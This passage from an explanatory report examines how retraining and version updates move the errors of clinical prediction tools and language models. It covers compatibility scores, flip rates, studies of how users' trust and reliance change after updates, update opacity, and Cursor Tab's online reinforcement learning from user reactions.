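| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

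In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis tools ranked patients by risk almost as well as before, but their risk estimates had already become less accurate. For a doctor who had learned to act on scores above 20%, that threshold would no longer have corresponded to the same actual risk.

The loss of calibration was much more strongly associated with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. For the deterioration tool, the association on a standardised scale was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data and only −0.05 for demographics. For the deterioration and sepsis tools, the inputs that went missing more often included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff had not yet completed. Like the test orders in Toronto, these are changes in how a hospital produces its data, and they can affect a model even when the patients are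 much the same.

These are associations from one organisation, and part of the decline may reflect success. If an alert leads staff to treat a patient in time, the predicted event may never happen, and the prediction counts as wrong. Kopanitsa raises this possibility, and the two tools that prompted ward staff to act lost the most calibration. Those tools also had the largest increases in missing data, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

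Hospitals can foresee some shifts. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, note that software updates and new clinical guidelines are often announced, so staff have time to work out which models these changes will affect. Other shifts, perhaps most, are subtler or are side effects of unrelated decisions.

### Whether a fixed model is safer

If locked models decline anyway, one response is to let them keep learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue for this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a reward signal, such as whether a user accepts its suggestion. Their argument covers what they call *measurable deployment*, where the system still receives a reward signal after release, but the world is too complex for it to find the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the resources it has.

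Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why the situation of such a system keeps changing. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. So do outside conditions, such as the seasons or the wear on a machine. The people in charge may revise the goals, and events will occur that training never covered. No fixed policy can remain the best under these conditions, so developers who stop the learning give up performance. In 2021, for instance, Lyft introduced a system that learns continually as it matches drivers with passengers, which added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

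Behdin and colleagues also address the objection that developers already adapt their systems by retraining them. They reply that people then decide when and how a system changes, which limits it to what people know. Another objection is that some tasks are stable. They accept this for a program that has completely solved checkers, but point out that even a robot arm repeating one movement wears out. They also concede that a system has nothing to learn from when there is no reward, and restrict their position to rewards that can be trusted.

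The most important objection for predictability is that developers can exhaustively test a fixed policy and catalogue its failure modes before release. Behdin and colleagues respond that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative" because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks.

The hospital evidence supports part of this reply, since a catalogue of failure modes does go out of date. But the reply is about how well a system performs, while the objection is about knowing where it fails. A system that keeps learning can earn more reward on average and still start failing in different places, as happened with the update to the readmission tool. A locked model's errors move only when the cases or their outcomes change, whereas a learning model's errors can also move because its answers change. An investigator who finds a new error in a locked tool can run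 last year's cases through it, confirm that it gives the same answers as before, and look for the cause in the data.

The argument also leaves out that human intervention gives someone a chance to test the new version and warn users. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise practitioners to keep validating a system while it learns and to have a fallback policy ready in case it behaves unexpectedly. Lyft ran extensive experiments that switched between policies in live use before its global rollout.

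The performance of many clinical tools is hard to measure after deployment. Lyft's system learns in real time from the outcomes of its matches, but outcomes for Kopanitsa's four tools took one day to eight weeks to arrive, and treatment prompted by a tool could distort them. Davis and colleagues think continuous learning has a role in medicine, but they warn that no model will withstand every shift and that models that keep learning need scrutiny of their own.

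## How a single update moves a model's errors

Retraining a declining model on newer data changes its answers, so a new version of the readmission tool can fail on different patients than the old version did, even if the hospital sees the same people.

### Why retraining does not preserve old successes

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the correct answers. For yes-or-no predictions, developers commonly use the logarithmic loss. Let *y* be 1 if a patient was readmitted and 0 if not, and let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability of readmission. The loss for that patient is

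−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

For a patient who was readmitted, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Bansal and colleagues point out that the formula depends only on the true outcome and the new model's estimate, not on the old version's answer.

Suppose the old version made 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and two possible replacements each make 80 on the same cases. Both replacements have the same confidence in every prediction. One repeats 80 of the old errors, while the other makes 80 new ones, on cases the old version got right. Both have the same loss, so ordinary training does not favour either, though some methods add a penalty for new errors.

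Many candidate models are usually about equally accurate overall but disagree on individual cases. This is called *model multiplicity*. For example, if two laboratory results usually rise together before a hospital readmission, one model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. The models agree on most patients but can disagree on a patient with only one high result. Small differences in the training records can determine which model a developer ends up with.

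The *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose loss is within a small margin *ε* of the best model's. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) treat this set as the models that might replace the current one. If these models often disagree, an update may change many predictions even if it barely changes accuracy.

### Counting the errors that move

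The *compatibility score*, which Bansal and colleagues introduced, is the share of the old version's successes that the new version keeps:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right).

The *flip rate* counts every changed prediction, for better or worse:

*F* = (cases whose prediction changes) ÷ (all cases).

Suppose that of 1,000 cases the old version gets 900 right and the new version gets 920 right, with a compatibility score of 0.95. Both versions are then right on 0.95 × 900 = 855 cases. The update therefore introduces 45 errors and fixes 65, and both versions are wrong on the remaining 35 cases.

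| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update introduces 45 new errors and fixes 65 old ones. Accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points, but 110 predictions change, a flip rate of 11%, if there are only two possible answers. Of the new version's 80 errors, 45 are on cases the old version got right. A user who knew exactly where the old version failed and checked only those cases would miss more than half of the new version's errors.

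A score of 0.95 has to be compared with the lowest score possible, which here is 0.91. The new version makes only 80 errors, so even if all of them were on cases the old version got right, it would still be right on 820 of those 900 cases. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would get 92% of those cases right, matching its overall accuracy. It would then make 72 new errors and score 0.92. Two accurate versions can therefore have a high compatibility score even when their errors have little in common.

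The score also doesn't show which users the new errors will affect. Bansal and colleagues call an update *globally compatible* if it makes no new errors, and *locally compatible* with a user's mental model if it makes none on the cases where the user trusts the system. An update with 45 new errors could be locally compatible for a doctor who always checks those cases herself but harmful for a colleague who trusts the tool on them. The score is also the same whether the 45 cases are scattered or all involve elderly patients, although users could learn only the second pattern.

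### Recidivism, credit and mortality

Bansal and colleagues simulated updates on three datasets to see how compatible ordinary retraining is. The models predicted whether a convicted person would reoffend, whether a borrower would default, and whether a patient would die in hospital. For each task, the researchers trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, minimising only the logarithmic loss. They used logistic regression and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

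| Model | Data | AUC, old version | AUC, new version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recidivism | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Mortality | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Recidivism | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Mortality | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

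Every update improved the AUC, but the new versions got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old versions had got right. The size of the improvement poorly predicted the size of this loss. On the mortality data, the neural network improved more than logistic regression and also stayed correct on far more of the cases it had previously got right.

These figures are much worse than a typical update would produce. Going from 200 to 5,000 examples is an extreme update, because a model trained on only 200 depends heavily on which examples it gets. The lowest score also implies that the old model was poor. If a new version loses 60% of the old successes and is still at least as accurate overall, the old version was right at most 62.5% of the time. The experiment still shows that better performance doesn't guarantee compatibility.

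### Retraining on children's diabetes data

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates using clinical data*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated more realistic updates using four US datasets on type 1 diabetes. The datasets covered 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weeks of glucose sensor readings. The model classified each week as high or low risk. A week was high risk if the participant had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

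The researchers chose logistic regression because it was the most stable of the four types of model they tried. They divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each participant in only one batch, and compared four strategies as new batches arrived:

- *No retraining* kept the first model.
- *Last-batch retraining* used only the most recent batch.
- *Subset retraining* used a random sample of all earlier batches, about the size of one batch.
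- *Full retraining* used everything collected so far.

They tested each model on the next batch, as would happen in real use. They also set aside a tenth of the participants as a fixed test group, to compare successive versions on the same people. They repeated this with different randomly selected groups.

The table gives the range across four separate analyses of the results, by sex, age, caregivers' education and family income. Arbitrariness is lower when models refitted on random resamples of the data agree more often about the same case. The detection gap is the difference between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught.

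| Strategy | AUC | Arbitrariness | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Last batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.20 |
| Subset | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.13–0.17 |
| Full | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.12–0.17 |

Retraining on the last batch alone was hardly better than never retraining. Subset retraining did better with about the same amount of data, so the advantage must have come from mixing older and newer participants. Full retraining was less arbitrary than subset retraining, although their AUCs were the same.

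Bilionis and colleagues conclude that last-batch retraining consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age but not for sex, where the detection gap was smallest with last-batch retraining, at 0.13, compared with 0.16 with full retraining and 0.21 with none.

Between one version and the next, 0 to 7% of predictions flipped. Under full retraining, models in the Rashomon set, which perform about equally well, disagreed with each other on about 20 to 32% of cases, and this disagreement generally fell as data accumulated. Flips were probably rarer because successive versions came from the same method and, under full retraining, from largely the same data. Disagreement within the Rashomon set is therefore a better guide to how many predictions an update could change than to how many a routine update will change. A developer who replaced the logistic regression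 with another type of model might see many more flips.

The flip rate doesn't show how many of these changes were new errors, and the study doesn't report compatibility scores. The models had an AUC of at most 0.65, so they were often wrong before the update, and many flips may have corrected errors.

Flips were more common in some groups. The study counted participants as unstable if more than 20% of their predictions flipped, which in practice meant at least one flip. Of older participants, 4.2% were unstable, compared with 1.3% of younger ones. The rate was 5.2% for female participants and 4.2% for male ones, 5.4% for those with lower family income and 3.6% for those with higher, and 5.1% for those with lower caregiver education and 4.4% for those with higher.

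These differences are small, and the study gives no significance tests for them. If half of the 496 participants were female, the difference between the sexes would be about two people. The results are a reason to measure flips separately for each group, but they are weak evidence that updates are generally worse for girls or poorer families.

### When more data hurts some patients

Developers often retrain a model after adding records from other hospitals to its training data. The extra records make the model less dependent on chance features of a small sample, but it can also learn patterns from them that don't hold at the hospital where it will be used.

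Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using models that predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They measured how much two hospitals differ by training a second model to tell the hospitals' records apart. At one hospital, a model trained only on local records had an AUC of 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826.

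At that hospital, adding records from the three most similar hospitals improved the model's overall score but reduced accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 0.750 to 0.500. At another hospital, the same rule for choosing data raised the worst group's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall, so the exact numbers mean little. But if the fall is real, the update introduced new errors in that group.

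Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found a similar pattern when they doubled training sets from 1,000 to 2,000 patients. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for both white and Black patients, but accuracy fell almost every time for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". At another hospital, the model sometimes did worse for some groups even when the added records came from the same hospital.

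In *When More is Less* (2023), adding a second dataset lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the site used for testing, which should have been the most favourable choice.

Tan and colleagues also tested simple rules for helping a particular group, such as choosing data from sources with the largest share of that group, the most patients from it, or the most similar patients. None of these properties reliably predicted whether the model's accuracy for that group would rise. Accuracy was lower where the share of patients the model predicted to have the outcome was further from the true share. But a developer can measure that gap only after training the model and collecting outcomes.

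### New errors between language model versions

A new language model often differs from its predecessor in much more than its latest training data, and developers may switch to it by changing one line of code. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested whether answers that were correct before such a switch stay correct after it. The models graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompt the same, turned off random word choice, and counted a grade as correct only if it exactly matched a human's.

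They describe their results as shares of the old version's correct grades, but the accuracy figures show that the results must be shares of all grades. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, and losing 28% of the old version's correct grades could not lower it that much. The last column below uses the accuracy figures for the two sets of queries to convert the results to shares of the old version's correct grades.

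| Update | Accuracy, 2019 queries | Accuracy, 2020 queries | New errors, share of all grades | New errors, share of old successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% | about 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% | about 38% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% | about 11% |
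| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% | about 5% |

The Llama update greatly improved accuracy, but the new model still failed on more than a quarter of the cases the old one had graded correctly. The small Gemini Flash update hardly changed accuracy, and new errors were rare (2.3%). Some of these new errors may come from variation between runs, because the outputs of commercial models can vary slightly even with random word choice turned off. Overall accuracy was nearly constant in repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models, but Yu and colleagues do not report how often individual grades changed. A new error may also be a disagreement of just one grade.

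The rate of new errors also depended on the prompt. The results above come from a short prompt that asks directly for a grade. A more complex prompt has the model first score how well the passage answers a list of questions. Switching to this prompt lowered new errors in the GPT update from 28.0% to 11.5% of all grades, but raised them from 4.8% to 11.5% in the update from Gemini 2.5 to 3.5 Flash.

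Many new errors had a recognisable cause. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' written reasoning in thousands of cases where a newer Gemini Flash model erred. With the short prompt, it attributed 31% of new errors to giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the complex prompt, 18% had sound reasoning but a final grade that contradicted it. People checked only 50 of these explanations, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an update can create new failure modes as well as scattered mistakes.

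In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured new errors on standard tests across five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | New errors, share of old successes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25–29% |
| GPQA (science multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29–47% |
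| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3–24% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10–25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10–14% |

On MMLU-Pro, the new models got wrong about the same share of the questions that the old models had answered correctly, whether overall accuracy fell slightly or rose by 14 points. The old models answered only 28 to 42% of the questions correctly, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a user could never have relied on. That explanation fits less well on GSM8K, where Qwen 3 got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly.

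Continuing to train an existing model can also move its weaknesses. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Thomson Reuters built by further training an open Qwen model, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. Its average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and the developers say they almost completely eliminated forgetting. But its coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and its score for robustness, one of the safety tests, fell from 66.7 to 60.3. Two of the 24 benchmarks in the average, political neutrality and long documents, accounted for about half of the gain. Someone who used the old model for programming would learn little from the average, and even the coding score does not show which tasks the new version gets wrong.

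### What developers can forecast

Developers can usually estimate how many cases will flip. Before a new version exists, they can train several near-equal models and measure how often the models disagree, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues propose. The diabetes results suggest that this method can greatly overstate the effect of a routine update. Once the new version exists, developers can run both versions on labelled cases. If 45 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases are new errors, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 6%, as long as future cases are similar. An estimate from another task or prompt is much less reliable, as the GPT update illustrates.

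Forecasting which cases will become new errors is harder. If new errors fell mainly on cases where the old model was unsure, users could watch those cases. Sheng and Lu tested this on questions the old model had answered correctly, using the AUC to measure how well low confidence predicted which ones the updated model would get wrong. On MMLU-Pro the AUC was 0.74 to 0.84, so low confidence was a useful warning. On the two programming tests the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, at worst no better than chance.

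The new model's confidence worked better on multiple choice, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly. Using it this way requires already knowing which questions those are. Across all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. For harder mathematics and programming, measuring the difference between the likelihoods that the two versions assigned to the same written answer often helped. No measure worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped.

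Unusual cases may deserve extra attention. Bilionis and colleagues tested a rule that withheld predictions for cases unlike anything in the training data. In several of their datasets, many of the participants whose predictions were withheld also had much higher flip rates than the others.

If the old version is still available, a developer can run both versions on the same cases and find every flip without knowing any correct answers. The comparison doesn't distinguish new errors from repairs, so a person has to check the changed cases. In the 1,000-case example, someone who reviewed the 110 changed predictions would find all 45 new errors but miss the 35 that both versions make.

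## What an update does to the people who rely on the model

The harm new errors do depends on whether users catch them. To test how people cope when a model starts making errors on different cases, Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin, the AI assistant in their CAJA game, while people were playing.

### Updating Marvin in the middle of a game

Each game lasted 150 rounds. Marvin was right 80% of the time until round 75, when an update raised its accuracy to 85%. The researchers divided players into three groups, which differed in where the new version failed:

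- *Same boundary.* Marvin still failed on the same kind of object. Accuracy can rise in this case if such objects appear less often or if Marvin gets some of them right.
- *Compatible boundary.* The failures shrank to part of the old pattern, for example from all blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors.
- *Incompatible boundary.* Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right.

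Players did better after a compatible update than with no update, but worse after an incompatible one, even though Marvin was now right more often. Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss to players having to relearn the error boundary. The error pattern grew from two features to three in both groups, so its length doesn't explain the difference.

Under the game's payoffs, a better assistant can cost players money. Suppose none of the new version's errors fit the old pattern. In 100 rounds, a player who follows her old rule accepts 80 recommendations, of which 65 are right and 15 are wrong. She earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, compared with $3.20 before the update. Once she knows the new boundary perfectly, she earns $3.40.

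Each round she plays by the old rule therefore costs her 3 cents compared with the old version, and each round after she has relearned gains her only 0.2 cents. She comes out ahead only if she relearns in less than a sixteenth of the time until the game ends or the next update arrives. With 75 rounds left, that is fewer than five rounds. The player described earlier took about 45 rounds to master her first pattern, and she made most of her mistakes during those rounds. If a wrong decision cost 4 cents instead of 16, relearning could take up to a seventh of the time. Real players relearn gradually, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that incompatible updates do the most damage where mistakes are expensive.

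Hatherley cites this experiment as evidence that a team's performance eventually returns to its earlier level. Bansal and colleagues report only that it stabilises again, which could be at a lower level. Doctors get feedback more slowly than CAJA players, so they would probably take much longer to adjust.

### How people judge a new version

An update can also change the reasons a system displays for its answers. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) isolated this effect by changing the explanations while keeping the recommendations the same. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 30 cases with help from an AI model, which highlighted the two features that contributed most to each prediction. Halfway through, the researchers told the workers that the model was being updated.

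In the first experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, which most of them knew little about. Changing the explanations had no reliable effect on their trust or satisfaction. The second experiment was about whether borrowers would repay their loans, which people had firmer ideas about. For 394 participants, the explanations began with features that people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and for some of them the update replaced these with sensible ones, such as income. For another 412, the change was from sensible features to irrelevant ones.

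The table compares participants whose explanations changed almost completely with those whose explanations stayed the same. The numbers are differences between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. "Understood the model" means the participant correctly answered three questions about the old version's predictions.

| Change in loan explanations | Trust, everyone | Trust, understood the model | Satisfaction, everyone | Satisfaction, understood the model |
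|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to sensible | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.38 | +0.69 |
| Sensible to irrelevant | −0.20 | −0.52 | −0.39 | −0.61 |

The two effects on trust across all participants are uncertain, since their 95% intervals just include zero. The effects were larger among people who understood the old version. The new explanations changed what participants did with the model less than what they said about it, and did not reliably change how often their final answers matched the model's in either experiment.

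Participants who noticed a bigger change in the explanations also tended to believe that the new version was more accurate, though they had little basis for this belief because they had no feedback on accuracy. Wang and Yin suggest that people are used to seeing new products advertised as better and assume that an updated model is better too. If so, a user who notices that a system now gives different reasons may trust it more when she should be checking it.

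Only 27 to 29% of participants answered all three questions about the old version correctly, even though the first 15 cases repeated just three patterns. Many users may therefore have no accurate mental model for an update to disrupt. An update can do the most harm to users who made the effort to learn how the old version behaved.

Users' first impressions of a model can also persist after the fault that caused them is fixed. *Rel-A.I* (2024) cites two studies in which people kept relying wrongly on an overconfident system after its stated confidence had become accurate. An update that fixes a fault may therefore do little good until users notice the fix.

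Experts may adapt better. Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people who knew enough about a subject adjusted their trust as they watched a model's performance change. They warn that their own results may not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. No later experiment seems to follow clinicians or other professionals through an update, although the medical literature may contain one.

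Chatbot users notice updates. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using. Ratings rose and fell from release to release, and reviewers often compared the new version unfavourably with an earlier one. They wrote about content filters, login problems and advertising as well as worse conversation and memory. The reviews show that people form expectations of a particular version, but a user who complains that a chatbot has become duller may not know where it now makes mistakes. Most experiments on reliance have used simple advice, such as whether an object is defective, and Anthis and colleagues think it is unclear how far the findings apply to generative AI.

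### Update opacity

Suppose the doctor wants to know why the readmission tool now gives a different prediction for a kind of patient she knows well. *Update opacity* is the inability of users to tell why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one. Hatherley, who introduced the term, defines it as an expert's inability to tell, by inspecting the model, why the new version gives *y* for an input *x* when the old version gave *z*.

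He treats update opacity as a special case of *inference opacity*, the inability to say why a model gives a certain output for a certain input. Update opacity concerns the relation between two versions rather than one version at one moment, so a doctor could have a good explanation of today's prediction and still not know what the old version did differently. A third kind, *training opacity*, is the inability to say how the training data produced the model's parameters, and it makes updates hard to anticipate.

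Hatherley worries that users will settle such disagreements by going along with the newest version, either because they are mentally exhausted or because they assume that newer means better. For a system with two possible answers, simple arithmetic shows how good that rule is. If accuracy rises by *Δ* and the flip rate is *F*, then among the cases where the versions disagree, the new version is right in a share

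½ + *Δ* ÷ (2*F*).

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, accuracy rose by 2 percentage points and 11% of predictions changed. The new version was right in 92% of all cases but in only 59% of the cases where the two versions disagreed (65 of 110). A user who trusted a changed answer because of the 92% overall accuracy would be far too confident. Trusting changed answers this way works even less well when an update changes many answers for a small gain in accuracy.

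When the old and new versions disagree, the better one to follow may also depend on the patient. Hatherley discusses *computational reliabilism*, the view that a user is justified in believing an output if a reliable system produced it. This view seems to favour the more accurate version. But Hatherley points out that reliability can be measured for the whole population, a local community or patients with one disease, and that a doctor may be more reliable than an AI system on one measure and less reliable on another. Similarly, the new readmission tool is more reliable than the old one overall but less reliable on elderly patients, so the doctor may do better to follow the old one for an elderly patient.

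Sometimes a model's answers before and after an update are both right for their time. After vaccination made COVID-19 less deadly, a retrained model should have estimated a lower risk for the same findings than it did a year earlier. A doctor who can't tell such a change from a new error doesn't know whether to reconsider how dangerous the disease is or how much to trust the model.

### Colleagues and guidelines also change

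One objection is that the concern about update opacity holds AI to a double standard. A senior colleague may give different advice this year than last year without explaining why. Medical bodies regularly revise guidelines on diabetes and cancer, and many doctors follow the new version without knowing the reasons for it.

Hatherley first replies that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors became confused and distrustful. He then gives several reasons to worry more about AI:

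- A colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed.
- Small updates can change a model's answers dramatically, while people's judgement is more stable.
- Users of AI are prone to automation bias, so they may not look for the mistake.
- One model can influence millions of decisions at once.

The first reason is sound but limited. A colleague's answer may be a rationalisation, and Hatherley makes the same complaint about many explanations of AI. Still, the doctor can test her colleague's reason by asking about a new case. A chatbot can also answer such questions, but a fluent explanation of why the previous version answered differently is not evidence of how either version worked.

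The second reason depends on the update. Some updates are probably no more disruptive than a colleague picking up new ideas. In the simulated diabetes updates described earlier, at most 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next, but the switch from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of the correct grades.

A model can affect far more patients than a colleague does, but a national guideline can also affect millions, and doctors may defer to it too. The more important difference is that a guideline's rule is written in words. If a new edition lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment, a doctor can work out which of her patients it affects, even if nobody tells her why the threshold moved. A neural network's update comes with no written rule that would let her do this in the same way. People do tolerate unexplained changes elsewhere, as the objection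 says, but they can often see what has changed, and users need to see that to know which cases to check again.

### Telling users what changed

Standard methods for explaining AI outputs do little to reduce update opacity. A heat map on a scan, for example, marks the areas that most influenced the current version's answer, but not the areas the previous version would have relied on. Hatherley adds that such methods only approximate a model's reasoning, and that researchers have obtained reassuring explanations even from untrained models.

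He proposes *bi-factual explanations*, which compare two things that actually happened. For example, one might explain why the current version diagnosed one patient with condition *y* when the old version diagnosed a similar patient with *z*. Most existing work instead addresses counterfactual questions, such as what income a loan applicant would have needed to be accepted. Bi-factual explanations would still be approximations, and they would give a busy doctor more to read. Wang and Yin's results also suggest a risk that people will judge a new version by whether its reasons sound familiar. Wang and Yin suggest highlighting what has changed in an explanation and telling users why, because an unfamiliar reason may reflect a real pattern the user didn't know about.

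Another approach is to show how the two versions behave. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people train an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves. A program then picked the ready-made agent that best matched their corrections and offered it as the update. The researchers compared four ways of presenting it:

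- a notice that the agent had been updated, with no demonstration
- both versions side by side on the board the participant had just corrected
- both versions on a randomly chosen board
- both versions on the board where their scores differed most.

The last method made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent, especially when the update had done harm. Participants tended to assume that their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

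The researchers needed a rule for scoring the agent's behaviour to find the most revealing board. A hospital would need the patients' true outcomes, or at least expert reviews of the cases on which the versions disagree. The most revealing board is also unusual, because it is chosen for having the biggest difference between versions. A new version might win easily on that board and do slightly worse on most others. In medicine, a few striking cases could mislead doctors unless they also learned how common such cases were.

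Developers could also issue *update cards*, short documents that come with each new version. Hatherley suggests they list new performance figures and any changes in the training data or in the model's biases, limitations and error boundary. But he argues that developers often neglect to revise the documents they already have, and that writing a card every other day would be impractical. He adds that the information may be too general to help with a particular patient, and that it describes the model's overall characteristics without explaining how its reasoning changed.

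That last limitation matters less for catching errors, because the doctor needs to know only that the new readmission tool fails on elderly patients, not why. A card reporting that accuracy rose from 95% to 98% would not help her and might make her less careful, but advice to stop relying on the tool for patients over 75 could prevent the harm. In the traffic light experiment described earlier, written rules about an AI system's strengths and weaknesses improved people's decisions, which gives some reason to think that she could use such advice.

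The developer can write that warning only after discovering the problem, which means testing the new version on enough elderly patients with known outcomes. A simple notice that the model has been updated is easier to provide, but it doesn't tell the doctor where to look for problems. Solomon and colleagues cite a study in which even a simple notice helped people regain trust after a system had failed, but that trust is useful only if the updated system is reliable.

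Where stakes are high, Hatherley often favours *interpretable* models, which are simple enough for users to follow, such as a small decision tree. He notes that experts disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. A user who could read both versions of a tree would know exactly which patients get a different answer, but not which of the changed answers are wrong, because a clear rule can still be mistaken. Developers can also reduce the need for explanation by training new versions to stay correct on cases the old version got right, though this lowers accuracy somewhat.

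### When the next update comes too soon

A reviewer catches a model's errors by knowing the subject and by knowing where that version of the model fails. Knowledge of the subject lets a doctor reject an absurd recommendation from any version, and automated tests can similarly catch a faulty function whichever version wrote it. But an update can make the reviewer's knowledge of where the model fails out of date.

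How long it takes to relearn depends mainly on how often the failures occur. Suppose the doctor discharges 20 patients a week and the developer updates the tool every three months. She sees about 260 patients with each version. If a version fails on a type of patient that makes up one in 500, she will meet such a patient about once every two versions. She can't learn that failure mode from experience, however attentive she is. Common failures are easier to learn before the next update, but not if updates come every five hours, as Cursor's can.

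In CAJA, if a player never has time to learn where a version of Marvin fails, her best strategy is either to accept every recommendation or to compute every answer herself. With an 85% accurate Marvin, always accepting earns 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents per hundred rounds. A player who knows exactly where an 80% accurate Marvin fails earns 320 cents. A player who can't predict its errors would need a 96% accurate Marvin to earn as much by always accepting (96 × 4 − 4 × 16 = 320). So frequent updates can improve the model and still leave the team worse off, unless they make it so accurate that knowing its weaknesses hardly matters.

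An organisation may not notice this loss if it treats human review as a fixed safeguard. In the made-up readmission example, a hospital that tested the doctor before the update would have recorded that she caught 40 of the tool's 50 mistakes (80%). After the update she caught none, although she was as skilled and careful as before.

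## What changes when a system learns continuously from its own use

A system that learns from its own use may change many times a day, which leaves users even less time to learn where each version fails. It also learns from users' reactions, so their mistakes can shape the next version.

### Cursor Tab

The programming tool Cursor includes a model called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will do next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning on users' reactions. The model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. If the model is confident enough, Cursor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

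Each reaction becomes a reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user will accept, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

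A *policy gradient* method then adjusts the weights. Let *π*(*a*|*s*) be the probability that the model takes action *a*, such as showing a certain suggestion, when the user's code is in state *s*. For a reward *R*, the method changes the weights by

*η* × *R* × ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*),

averaged over many users. Here *η* is a small step size, and ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion therefore becomes more likely in similar situations, and a rejected one becomes less likely.

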